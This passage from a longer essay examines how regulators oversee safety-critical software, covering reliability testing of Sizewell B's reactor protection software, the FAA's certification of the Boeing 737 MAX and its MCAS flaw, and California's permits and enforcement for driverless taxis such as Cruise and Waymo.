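| 1 in 10,000 | 46,050 | 160 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 460,515 | 4.4 years |
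| 1 in 10 million | 46 million | 438 years |

Showing that a program is ten times more reliable takes ten times as many tests. If a test fails, the engineers have to fix the fault and start counting again, because the earlier tests were run on a different program.

The formula can also be used to calculate how much confidence a given set of tests justifies. At the Canadian plant at Darlington, engineers demonstrated about 10,000 successful shutdowns on randomly generated accidents. If those accidents were representative, the result gives 99 percent confidence that the system fails less than about once in 2,200 demands. It also gives only 63 percent confidence that the system meets the figure of 1 in 10,000 that Welbourne understood the plant to claim for each of its two systems.

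To be representative, the simulated accidents have to occur in the same proportions as real ones would. Somebody also has to judge every result correctly. According to a research summary from REF 2021, Britain's national review of university research, the difficult part was building new models of how accidents develop and finding ways to sample from them at random, not the statistics.

The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines what happens when an assessor cannot be sure of this. A long run of successes might then mean only that the tests were too similar, and further successes can eventually make the assessor less confident in the software. This does not happen if the assessor has good reason to think the program might contain no faults. Only a simple program is likely to justify that belief,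 which is a strong argument for keeping protection software simple.

Two papers from 1993 explain why testing cannot establish very high reliability. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered targets like those for aircraft, where a critical system may have to fail less than once in a billion hours. By the formula above, 99 percent confidence in that figure would take about 4.6 billion hours of operation without a failure, or 525,000 years. Running many copies at once would shorten this, but not nearly enough. Butler and Finelli also rejected combining several less reliable programs, because nobody could show by experiment that the programs would fail independently.

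Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. An assessor who knows only that a program has run for a certain time without failing can give it only about an even chance of running that long again. Likewise, if the assessor starts by treating every failure probability as equally likely, then after n successful tests the chance that the next n also succeed is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), just over one half. Predicting much further ahead than the tests have gone requires other evidence, such as a proof or a very simple design.

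Software can still be extremely reliable. Some aircraft software has run for many years in hundreds of aircraft without a failure. But regulators have to decide whether to allow software before it has that record. The same arithmetic limits what test mileage can show about driverless cars.

### The second system

Sizewell B has a second protection system that uses hard-wired circuits and contains no software, so Nuclear Electric did not try to show that the software in the first was extremely reliable. The safety case needed the software to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands, and relied on the secondary system to fail no more than once in 10,000.

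Welbourne gave a rough calculation that shows why a reactor needs both. Some faults, such as a loss of the water supply to the boilers, may happen up to ten times a year. If regulators want fewer than one release of radioactive material in a million years, protection against these faults can fail no more than once in 10 million demands. Testing a single program to that standard would take the 438 years in the table. With two systems that fail independently, the probability that both fail is

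1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000

Multiplying the two systems' failure probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. A fire or an earthquake might disable both systems, and the designers of both might misunderstand the same kind of accident. Littlewood and colleagues thought independence especially hard to defend when both systems use software, because separate teams of programmers often make mistakes on the same difficult cases. They suggested assuming that a second program improves reliability by little more than a factor of ten. Two programs that each fail once in 1,000 demands would then fail together about once in 10,000, compared with once in a million if their failures were independent.

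Simple circuits are easier to trust because their parts can fail in only a few ways, which engineers can list and test. In Perrow's account of normal accidents, safety devices can be dangerous because they add complexity, and a simple backup adds less of it.

According to Hansard (1989), the computers were to protect against all faults, and the secondary circuits only against the "less unlikely" ones. For rare faults, the reactor depends on the software alone. If such a fault happens once in 10,000 years and the software fails once in 1,000 demands, the fault will go unprotected about once in 10 million years. That may be acceptable, but only if both estimates are about right.

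The backup therefore greatly reduced how much confidence the inspectorate needed in the software. It did not remove the need for expertise, because defending even the 1 in 1,000 figure took 250 person-years.

### Did the inspectorate ask for enough?

The Independent's *Doubts are voiced on Sizewell safety* (1992) reported that members of the government's advisory committee expected the software to contain undetected design faults and worried that the backup system did not cover every accident. The inspectorate had also asked Nuclear Electric to consider extending the backup as a "prudent" measure. A company spokesman denied that the backup was inadequate in any way.

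In January 1993 the British Computer Society, the professional body for computing, sent the inspectorate an open letter. Wilkie (1993) reported in *Doubts raised over safety at Sizewell* that the society found it "unsatisfactory" to depend on every item in a program of 100,000 lines. It also saw gaps in the evidence that the program matched its specification, and suggested upgrading the backup. Nuclear Electric replied that the safety case did not depend on perfect software. This was a good answer for accidents that the backup covered, but a weaker one for others.

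A minister told Parliament that officials had also answered about 300 preprinted postcards from the public on the subject (Hansard, 1993). By March, the inspectorate had told the society that it was already addressing every safety issue in the letter, and Nuclear Electric had decided that the system needed no changes, according to another written answer (Hansard, 1993).

The assessors, including the inspectorate, agreed that the software met its target of 1 in 1,000, based on the quality of the development process, the analysis of the code, and the tests. The critics' best argument was that the tests should have matched the frequencies of real accidents, so that the formula would apply and the inspectorate could measure the failure probability directly. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that there was no objective way to settle whether the extra confidence was necessary. Running such tests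 would have taken only about 16 days of machine time, very little compared with 250 person-years, but building realistic accident models would have taken much longer.

British engineers later adopted this kind of testing. At the Dungeness B power station, a computer system passed 395 statistical tests without a failure, which gave 98 percent confidence that it would fail on fewer than 1 in 100 demands. In slides for the energy company EDF, Kuball (2024) listed statistical testing as one way an owner can build confidence in software independently of its manufacturer.

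The opposite complaint was that the assessment cost too much. Littlewood and colleagues called it very expensive for the "rather modest" reliability it established. Welbourne advised caution about recommending computers for reactor protection, because nobody could predict what regulatory approval would cost. Canada's experience had been worse in some ways. The regulator there decided to apply IEC 880 to Darlington when the work was well advanced, and the designers had to produce a great deal of extra evidence. Afterwards, nobody could get approval to change the software, because it was judged infeasible to show that a change was harmless.

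France could spread the work of assessing its protection software, which had about 40,000 lines, across the 20 reactors of one series that ran it. If Britain had built 20 copies of Sizewell B, the 250 person-years would have come to 12.5 per reactor. The French also accepted a second computer system as the backup, which Littlewood's group would probably have thought a riskier assumption.

The argument about cost continues. In an interim report, the British government's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025) found the country's nuclear regulation generally effective at keeping plants safe, but people in the industry told it that the system was slow and costly. Bishop (2025), a software safety specialist with decades of experience in such assessments, thought some of the criticism was fair. In *Nuclear regulations in transition*, he recommended building a series of identical reactors and assessing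 the design once. He also warned that Britain has too few qualified assessors, partly because it went so long without building new plants. An agency that had the expertise to assess one reactor can evidently struggle to find it for the next.

Thirty years of operation can't show whether the inspectorate asked for enough. Even if the software had handled 100 real demands without failing, the formula would give 99 percent confidence only that it fails less than about once in 22 demands.

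### Whether these methods work for learned AI

Assessors could check the Sizewell B program line by line because each line was there to meet a requirement. A neural network's code may be short, but its behavior depends on millions or billions of numbers that a computer adjusted during training. Nobody wrote a requirement for any one of those numbers, so an assessor could read all of them without learning whether the network is safe.

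Littlewood's group advised against neural networks in high-integrity systems in 1998, because they could behave unpredictably and nobody could readily check their recommendations. *Assured Autonomy*, a workshop report by Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020), described the lack of clear requirements as a major obstacle to verifying new kinds of autonomous systems. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, by Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), found that most existing standards had little to offer on autonomy or uncertainty. If an AI writes ordinary code, however, engineers can check that code just as they checked Westinghouse's.

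The test formula still works for a learned system, because it makes no assumptions about how the system works internally. But the test demands must represent real use, which is much harder to define for a system that talks to the public than for one that monitors a reactor's pressure. The system must also stay the same during testing. If a company updates its model every week and the tests take 16 days, it will replace each version before the tests on it are finished.

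A separate backup may be the most useful idea to borrow, because it can limit the damage from software that nobody fully understands. British inspectors already expected a separate safety system to protect against any computer whose failure could affect safety, such as one that controls a reactor in normal operation. Under that rule, a machine-learning program might adjust a reactor's power as long as simple circuits could shut the reactor down if the pressure rose too high.

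Nuclear regulators have kept most of this approach. ONR advises its inspectors that computer-based safety systems are too complex for traditional reliability assessment and need case-by-case analysis, with independent assessment where warranted. At Hinkley Point C, a larger plant under construction in Somerset, the protection software must pass an independent check before anyone loads fuel. Nuclear Engineering International's *Atkins to verify the safety of reactor protection software* (2020) reports that the engineers would again use MALPAS. When ONR assessed a small reactor designed by Rolls-Royce, it still treated a separate hard-wired protection system as good practice.

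The British, American and Canadian nuclear regulators published a joint paper in 2024, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It distinguishes uses of AI by how much autonomy the system has and how serious a failure would be. A program that helps staff search maintenance records would therefore face far less scrutiny than one that could act on the reactor. A company that wanted to replace the Sizewell B computers with a neural network would need a substitute for the line-by-line analysis, and would probably find it easier to keep the old software.

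Other industries may have trouble copying the backup. A reactor's protection system can detect danger from a few measurements and shut the reactor down. An AI that gives bad financial advice may produce no reading that a simple circuit could detect, and by the time the harm is measurable, stopping the AI may not undo it.

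## Aircraft: how the FAA missed the danger in the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, had the kind of expertise that Allen found missing at the CFTC. It employed flight-control engineers and test pilots and had supervised aircraft software for decades. But in March 2017 it certified the Boeing 737 MAX with a dangerous flaw in a flight-control program, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

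MCAS could move part of the tail without a pilot's command, but this was not full automation, because pilots were aboard and could counteract it. The FAA had delegated the checking to Boeing, whose own employees did most of the work of certifying the aircraft.

### Company employees who certify for the government

Before the FAA approves a new design, the manufacturer must show that the design meets federal safety standards, and the FAA must find that it does. The law lets the FAA appoint private individuals to do part of its job, and the agency has done so for more than 50 years.

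The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives the most detailed account of how this worked for the MAX. Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation. Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But much of the House report's evidence on staffing and delegation comes from outside reviews.

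Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers, many of whom worked for manufacturers, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization program, which took full effect in 2009. Under this program, the FAA authorizes companies instead of individuals, and experienced companies such as Boeing choose and manage the employees who act for the agency. Boeing had about 1,500 such representatives. They had to decide as the FAA would, but Boeing paid and supervised them, and its managers handled most of their contact with FAA experts, which spared the experts many routine inquiries. An engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that under the old one "we knew we'd lose our livelihood" for failing to judge as the FAA would, and that this check no longer existed.

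The program was meant to let companies certify familiar, low-risk designs while the FAA concentrated on new or safety-critical ones. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016 Boeing had 79 of 91, or 87 percent. A share that high was fairly normal for the industry. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification work on their own aircraft.

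### What MCAS did

Boeing wanted to compete quickly with a fuel-efficient Airbus, so it put larger engines on the existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the engines further forward and higher up. This changed how the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Engine thrust could push the nose up further and cause a stall, in which the wings lose lift. In one test maneuver that the FAA requires, the control column also became easier to pull when it should have offered smooth resistance.

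MCAS corrected this by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small adjustable wing at the tail, to push the nose down. In the original design, MCAS acted only at high speed, when both the angle of attack and the G-force were unusually high, and it could move the stabilizer at most 0.6 degrees.

Test pilots then found that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at low speed. On 30 March 2016, Boeing's program managers approved a redesign that let MCAS act at low speed and move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times as far as before. Because an aircraft can stall at low speed without a high G-force, the new version could act on the angle of attack alone. It took that reading from one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. If a pilot brought the nose back up with the electric trim switches, MCAS waited five seconds and acted again if the reading was still high. The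 stabilizer had only about 5 degrees of nose-down movement, so two uncorrected activations could take it close to its limit.

Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for an Air Force refueling tanker. That version used at least two sensors, had less power, and moved the stabilizer only once per activation. A pilot could stop it by pulling back on the controls.

A mechanic fitted a refurbished sensor to the Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed, and the sensor gave false readings. On the next flight, an off-duty pilot in the spare seat worked out what was happening and told the crew to cut the power to the stabilizer with two switches. They landed safely, but the captain did not record that they had used the switches. The following day, another crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft dived into the sea. The Ethiopian Airlines crew did cut the power, but they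 were flying too fast to turn the stabilizer by hand. They switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

### What the FAA knew

Boeing told the FAA that MCAS existed, but tried not to draw attention to it. At a meeting in 2013, Boeing employees worried that calling it a new function might lead to "greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to Speed Trim, an older program that also moves the stabilizer. One of the authorized representatives, whose job was to act for the FAA, agreed.

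In 2012 a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator, and found the outcome "catastrophic". Boeing repeated this finding in internal records from 2015 to 2018, and several authorized representatives knew about it, but nobody told the FAA, because no rule required it.

The result mattered because certification standards set how reliable a system must be by the worst its failure could do. They allow a "major" failure about once in 100,000 flight hours, but a catastrophic one no more than about once in a billion. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major because it assumed pilots would respond within about four seconds. If it had assumed some pilots would take 10 seconds, the standard would have been 10,000 times stricter, and no single sensor could have met it. The slow test may have been unusual, since Boeing's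 records gave four seconds as the typical reaction, but thousands of crews would fly the MAX and some of them would be slow to respond.

Only part of the FAA knew about the 2016 redesign. Its test pilots in Seattle knew because they took part in the test flights, but the office that supervised Boeing did not, because Boeing had not updated the relevant certification plans. The group that set training requirements did not know either. A few hours after Boeing's managers approved the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked that group to let the company remove MCAS from the flight crew manual, and an official agreed. The committee could not establish whether the pilot knew about the redesign when he asked. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the training group about MCAS. A jury acquitted the chief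 technical pilot of fraud in 2022.

Boeing replied to the committee that it had repeatedly disclosed MCAS by name, had called it "new", and had told the FAA that it would work at low speeds. This is partly true, since FAA staff watched the enlarged version in flight. But *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of regulators from several countries that the FAA had commissioned, found that Boeing's certification documents would not have shown FAA engineers which sensors MCAS used or how far it could move the stabilizer. The information the agency did have was scattered among groups that were not in touch with one another.

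The FAA and Boeing produced 88 "issue papers" on particular features of the MAX, and none was about MCAS. The panel believed that FAA engineers would have demanded one if they had fully understood MCAS. Such a paper would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the part of the tail that pilots use to raise the nose.

Boeing made the final judgment about the risk. The FAA at first kept the right to approve two safety assessments that covered MCAS. In December 2016 it accepted one and delegated its approval to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected the other because of errors, but at the same time allowed Boeing to approve the corrected version. It certified the aircraft two months later. After the first crash, FAA staff reviewed the paperwork again and found gaps, but their draft review did not identify any violation of the rules.

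### Competing explanations

Several explanations of the failure are plausible, and they have different implications for Allen's argument.

The FAA's thin staffing is the most direct support for her argument. The office that supervised Boeing had about 45 employees, of whom 24 were engineers and only six were senior engineers. There was one engineer for about every 62 authorized representatives, and the engineers also had their own certification work. According to Insurance Journal (2019), the joint panel found that the FAA had assigned "an inadequate number" of specialists to the MAX. An agency can therefore have expertise overall but too little where it is needed.

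The FAA's excessive delegation also supports her argument. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reports the panel's conclusion that the FAA knew too little about the program, and was too little involved in it, to properly assess Boeing's certification work on MCAS. The FAA kept its formal authority, since it could have taken back any task at any time. But delegation becomes abdication when a regulator gives up its means of checking the work, and the FAA had given up much of that.

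Withheld information is harder to fit into her argument. The FAA's engineers could have run their own simulator test of a false MCAS activation, but saw no reason to because Boeing had presented MCAS as a small change to a familiar system. Better engineers at the FAA might have asked more questions, but Boeing's own experts did ask the right ones. In December 2015 an authorized representative asked whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS. In June 2016 another Boeing employee, who advised the representatives, asked what would happen if the sensor gave a false reading, and a colleague wrongly answered that MCAS would shut down immediately. Even the MAX's chief project engineer told the committee that when he approved the design, he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor and could activate repeatedly.

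Closer study of the code would not have helped much either, because MCAS broadly did what its engineers had specified. The mistakes were in that specification and in what Boeing expected of pilots. Assessors could have traced every line of code back to a requirement, as they did at Sizewell B, and still approved the software.

The FAA shared those expectations, since its own guidance assumed a four-second response. Pilots were supposed to step in if MCAS failed, yet the agency had let Boeing remove MCAS from their manual. Indonesian investigators thought that a crew who had never heard of MCAS might mistake it for Speed Trim. Others put more of the blame on the airlines and crews. The US National Transportation Safety Board accepted that MCAS had helped cause the Ethiopian crash, but objected that Ethiopia's final report included too little about the crew's performance. That objection is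 reasonable, but it does little to defend a design that depended on every crew responding quickly and correctly.

Commercial pressure is the strongest evidence that expertise alone does not keep an agency in control. Simulator training would have cost Boeing's customers money, so Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to switch to the MAX without it. That gave the company a reason to play down MCAS. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of the authorized representatives who responded said they had perceived "undue pressure".

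There was also pressure inside the FAA. In February 2019 its engineers rejected Boeing's plan to remove copper foil that protected the wings of its 787 from lightning. Boeing appealed, and FAA managers overruled the engineers a week later. The engineers may have been too cautious, but the agency had expertise on this question. In a later survey of the FAA's safety staff, 56 percent of respondents from the certification service thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the safety staff took part, so unhappy employees may be overrepresented.

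The FAA's response to the first crash supports the same conclusion. By December 2018 its specialists understood the problem well enough to estimate that MCAS could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and relied on an emergency notice that reminded pilots how to cut power to the stabilizer but did not mention MCAS. The Ethiopian aircraft crashed in March 2019.

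### How an agency loses expertise

The MAX suggests that an agency can lose expertise by no longer doing the work, though Allen's "until" makes it sound permanent once acquired. The FAA staff who knew about the redesign were the test pilots, who still flew the aircraft themselves, while the engineers who had handed their part of the checking to Boeing did not know.

The joint panel thought that FAA engineers "may not have had the technical insight, due to lack of involvement" to judge whether the MAX complied. Some were new and had limited experience of certification. Engineers presumably learn which assumptions tend to be wrong by reviewing safety assessments, and they can teach this to new colleagues. They have less opportunity to learn it if they mostly audit a company's procedures. In 2015 the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA's oversight of delegated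 work often turned up minor problems such as paperwork errors.

Unions representing FAA staff warned about this in February 2017, a month before the agency certified the MAX. They said a planned reorganization would cut engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60 percent, and that audits months or years afterwards were unlikely to find unsafe designs. The unions had an interest in protecting their members' jobs, but their warning describes what happened with MCAS fairly well.

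None of this proves that the FAA's expertise declined. Nobody seems to have measured its engineers' skills before and after 2005. Aircraft were also becoming more complicated in those years, so the agency could have fallen behind even if its engineers were as skilled as before. Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) describes the panel's finding that certification requirements had not kept up with complex systems.

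### The case for delegation

The FAA could not easily do all this work itself. It would need to hire many hundreds of engineers to replace Boeing's representatives, and compete with Boeing for them. The people who know a design best usually work for the company that made it. Aviation regulators in other countries delegate for the same reasons.

Defenders also point out that American airlines had only one passenger death in about 90 million flights from 2010 to 2018. This record is impressive, but it is weaker evidence for the current form of delegation than it looks. It covers every aircraft in service, and the FAA had certified many of them before the new program began. It also leaves out the MAX crashes, because both airlines were foreign. The FAA granted few entirely new approvals under the program in those years, and regulators had to ground two aircraft that went through it, the 787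 and the MAX, because they were unsafe.

Even so, the joint panel favored improving the system over replacing it, according to AVweb's *Review Panel*. According to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*, the inspector general found in 2021 that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that weaknesses in it led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. Two Republican leaders of the House committee had taken a similar view in response to an earlier report, blaming assumptions that the FAA and Boeing now had to reconsider, according to AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement on the DOT Inspector General's Boeing 737*. If they are right, the FAA might have made the same mistake had it done all the work itself. But its own engineers would not have had Boeing's schedule to protect, and they might have noticed that the company's documents were out of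 date.

### Repairs since the crashes

The FAA grounded the MAX in March 2019 and let it fly again in November 2020. FAA (2022) lists the main faults in MCAS as its use of a single sensor, its repeated activation and its power over the stabilizer. The revised program compares both sensors, acts only once for each high reading, and leaves pilots enough control to overcome it. But Senate Commerce Committee investigators concluded that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" the simulator tests the FAA used to check the repair. The tests measured how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, and the earlier assumption about that reaction time had been wrong.

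In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew, including how it might fail. The FAA must approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf, and must review assumptions about pilots' behavior before it delegates findings on critical systems. The law also forbids companies from interfering with those employees. These changes close the gap in the rules that let Boeing withhold the 10-second test from the FAA, though the agency still needs engineers who can tell when a disclosure is incomplete. *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reports that two months after the law passed, the inspector general warned that "much work remains".

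The FAA also took back some of the work. It stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. These certificates confirm that a finished aircraft is safe to operate, and issuing them is the last stage of production. If the FAA had issued them itself from the start, it still would not have caught the flaw in MCAS, because each aircraft matched the design it had approved. But it might have caught that a required alert, meant to warn pilots that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, did not work on some MAX aircraft, which Boeing knew when it delivered them.

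The FAA still missed a defect when it did the final check itself. In January 2024, when the agency was issuing every MAX certificate, a panel blew out of the side of a MAX in flight because bolts were missing. The FAA responded by limiting production and putting inspectors in the factory to watch assembly, as described in American Machinist's *FAA Allowing Boeing to Certify 737s, 787s*.

Boeing got part of the job back on 29 September 2025, when it and the FAA began issuing certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft on alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). This let the FAA compare Boeing's checks with its own. After eight months, the FAA had found similar production quality in both sets of weeks, and since 20 July 2026 Boeing has again issued the certificates for all MAX and 787 aircraft (FAA, 2026).

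The trial was a sensible example of staged permission, in which an agency widens its approval as evidence comes in. It was better suited to common defects than to rare ones, which are hard to find in eight months, and similar results could also mean that both sets of inspectors missed the same things. The FAA says its inspectors will now spend more time on problems earlier in production. They may well learn more about how Boeing builds aircraft by being on the factory floor than they did by signing certificates at the end of the line, unless the agency later hands the earlier inspections to Boeing too.

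## Driverless taxis in California and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) mostly deals with people, testing and licensing drivers and taking licenses away from dangerous ones. Since 2018 it has also issued permits for cars that use public roads with nobody at the wheel. These cars are fully automated, since their software steers and brakes without a person approving each action. A mistake can kill a pedestrian who never agreed to the risk.

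The DMV relies on permits, company reports and the power to stop a fleet, rather than certifying driving software line by line as British assessors did at Sizewell B. If these tools are enough to keep it in control, Allen's argument has a weak premise, because a regulator could control a fully automated activity without being able to assess the software.

### What disappeared with the driver

New drivers in California must pass a written test and a road test. A police officer who sees a driver run a red light can write a ticket, and a driver with enough tickets can lose their license. When a car has no driver, there is nobody to test, fine or disqualify. Clint Crowe, a Georgia legislator who co-sponsored tougher penalties for passing school buses, made this point about his state's law in Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses*. Most traffic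 penalties in Georgia are a fine or a suspended license, and both assume a driver.

California treats the company as the driver. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means offering the cars for public use. A company that wants to carry paying passengers also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. The Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for state legislators, reports that 36 companies had permits to test with a driver, but only Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was running a driverless service under a deployment permit.

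The federal government regulates the vehicle itself, through the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA can investigate a suspected defect and order a recall, and since 2021 it has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. It does not approve cars before companies put them on the road, and no federal agency requires the software to pass a driving test.

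The division of work between the two state agencies caused trouble in San Francisco. In January 2023 the county's transportation authority asked the utilities commission to reject Waymo's plans for citywide commercial service, citing emergency calls about driverless cars that had stopped in traffic, some for hours. In August the commission still let Waymo and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, charge fares across the city at all hours. Within days, Cruise cars had blocked emergency crews, stalled at intersections and collided with a fire truck. The DMV could suspend or revoke Cruise's permits but had no milder formal power, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

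California wrote its rules on moving violations for human drivers, so police who stopped a driverless car had nobody to ticket. This happened in September 2025 in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, after a Waymo made an illegal U-turn.

A law that California passed in 2024 partly closes the gap. Since 1 July 2026, officers have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", according to the law firm Covington (2026). The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer saw a clear danger of injury. The notice carries no fine. Under section 38752 of the California Vehicle Code, it creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the company can contest it. An earlier version of the bill would have held manufacturers liable for their cars' violations, but the Judicial Council of California (2024), which sets policy for the state's courts,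 opposed it.

The notices carry no fine, but a fine of a few hundred dollars would mean little to Alphabet, whereas its permit is worth a great deal. Assemblymember Phil Ting's office (2024), which promoted the bill, expected the DMV to use the notices as data and adjust permits when a pattern appeared. The weakness is that the DMV learns about a violation from the company that committed it, because the officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers and the company passes it on. The DMV could check for missing notices by asking police departments for their own records.

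### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a woman in a San Francisco crosswalk and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard and stopped with her underneath. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which pulling over would be reasonable, so the car drove on and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7 miles an hour.

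Cruise staff met DMV and Highway Patrol officials the next day. In its suspension order, the California DMV (2023) said that the video it saw at this meeting ended at the first stop, and that Cruise did not mention that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency. It asked for the rest of the video and received it on 13 October.

Cruise replied that it had shown officials the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate later reported that staff had tried to play all of it but had trouble with the internet connection, and that nobody had told the officials about the dragging. The connection trouble makes the omission look less like a plan to deceive the DMV, but it doesn't excuse the omission, because Cruise's staff already knew what had happened to the woman.

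On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, with immediate effect and no end date. Its main reasons were that the cars might not respond safely after hitting a pedestrian and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. To get the permits back, Cruise would have to show that it had corrected the problems, which it never did. Within days of the suspension, it had stopped driverless service across the country.

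The financial penalties came later and were small. Cruise paid $112,500 to settle with the utilities commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA over incomplete crash reports, and $500,000 under an agreement with federal prosecutors in which it admitted filing a false report to influence an investigation. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. It blamed cost and competition, so the suspension was probably only one cause, but the suspension hurt Cruise far more than the $2.1 million in penalties did.

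The DMV did all this without knowing why the software had pulled over. In 2021, it had also quickly revoked the permit of another company, Pony.ai, after a test car hit a road divider and a sign. NHTSA later traced that crash to tiny rounding errors that had made the driving system shut itself off 2.5 seconds earlier. The DMV's formal authority was enough to stop both companies without a software engineer. These cases count against reading Allen's claim to mean that an agency without engineers is helpless.

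But the DMV's control depended on learning what had happened. It did not have the complete video for ten days, and Cruise's cars stayed on the road for three weeks after the collision. Software engineers at the DMV would have helped only if they had thought to demand the car's complete records. An agency can refuse a permit based on evidence a company gives it, but that works badly when the company chooses how much of the video to show. The DMV overcame this problem because a second agency had its own information.

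### California's new rules

In April 2026 the California DMV adopted rules that address several of these weaknesses (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The DMV can now limit the size of a company's fleet, where it drives, how fast and in what weather, so it no longer has to choose between making a request and shutting the company down. It can also demand video and records of a car's speed, braking and steering, and may restrict the permit of a company that ignores a request for information.

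Under the old rules, companies had to send the DMV crash reports for cars they were testing but not for cars in public service, though in practice they sent both. The DMV also learned about cars stopped in traffic mainly from social media and the news. In December 2025, for instance, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic signals and left Waymos stopped in the road. Companies must now report such stoppages, along with crashes, failures of the driving system and total miles driven.

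The permits come in stages. A company must drive 50,000 miles with a safety driver before it can test ordinary cars without one, and another 50,000 before it can apply for a deployment permit. It must also write a safety case, as Nuclear Electric did for Sizewell B.

The mileage requirement is a weak test of safety. According to Waymo's estimates, human drivers in the cities it serves have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. A car with the same rate would have an 83 percent chance of completing 50,000 miles without an injury crash. Even a car five times as dangerous would have a 39 percent chance. The miles might expose a car that is very bad at everyday driving, but the DMV has to rely mainly on the safety case, so it needs staff who can judge whether a safety case is sound.

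### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus and then drove on while the stop arm was still out. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a media report of an incident in Atlanta that day. Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought it very likely that there had been other such incidents.

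Waymo explained the cause in a form it filed with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had long included instructions to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. An August 2025 update changed how the software predicted the behavior of other road users. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was holding the bus up, and moved. The old instructions and the new prediction method together produced behavior that neither would have produced alone, as in Perrow's normal accidents.

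Waymo installed a fix in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and announced a formal recall in December. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. The Austin school district had counted 19 violations in the city, five of them after Waymo wrote on 5 November to reassure it about software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. The district asked Waymo to stop driving at times when children were getting on and off buses. In an email to the company, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, NHTSA official Tanya Topka (2025) asked whether it had stopped.

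The violations continued. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle in its direction to stop for a bus picking up children. According to the federal accident investigator's report, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

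This incident complicates Allen's advice to keep a human in the loop, because a human gives an agency someone to question afterwards but may not improve the decision. The software had stopped correctly, and a person in another state, presumably with a limited view of the street, gave it the wrong answer. Five human drivers passed the same bus.

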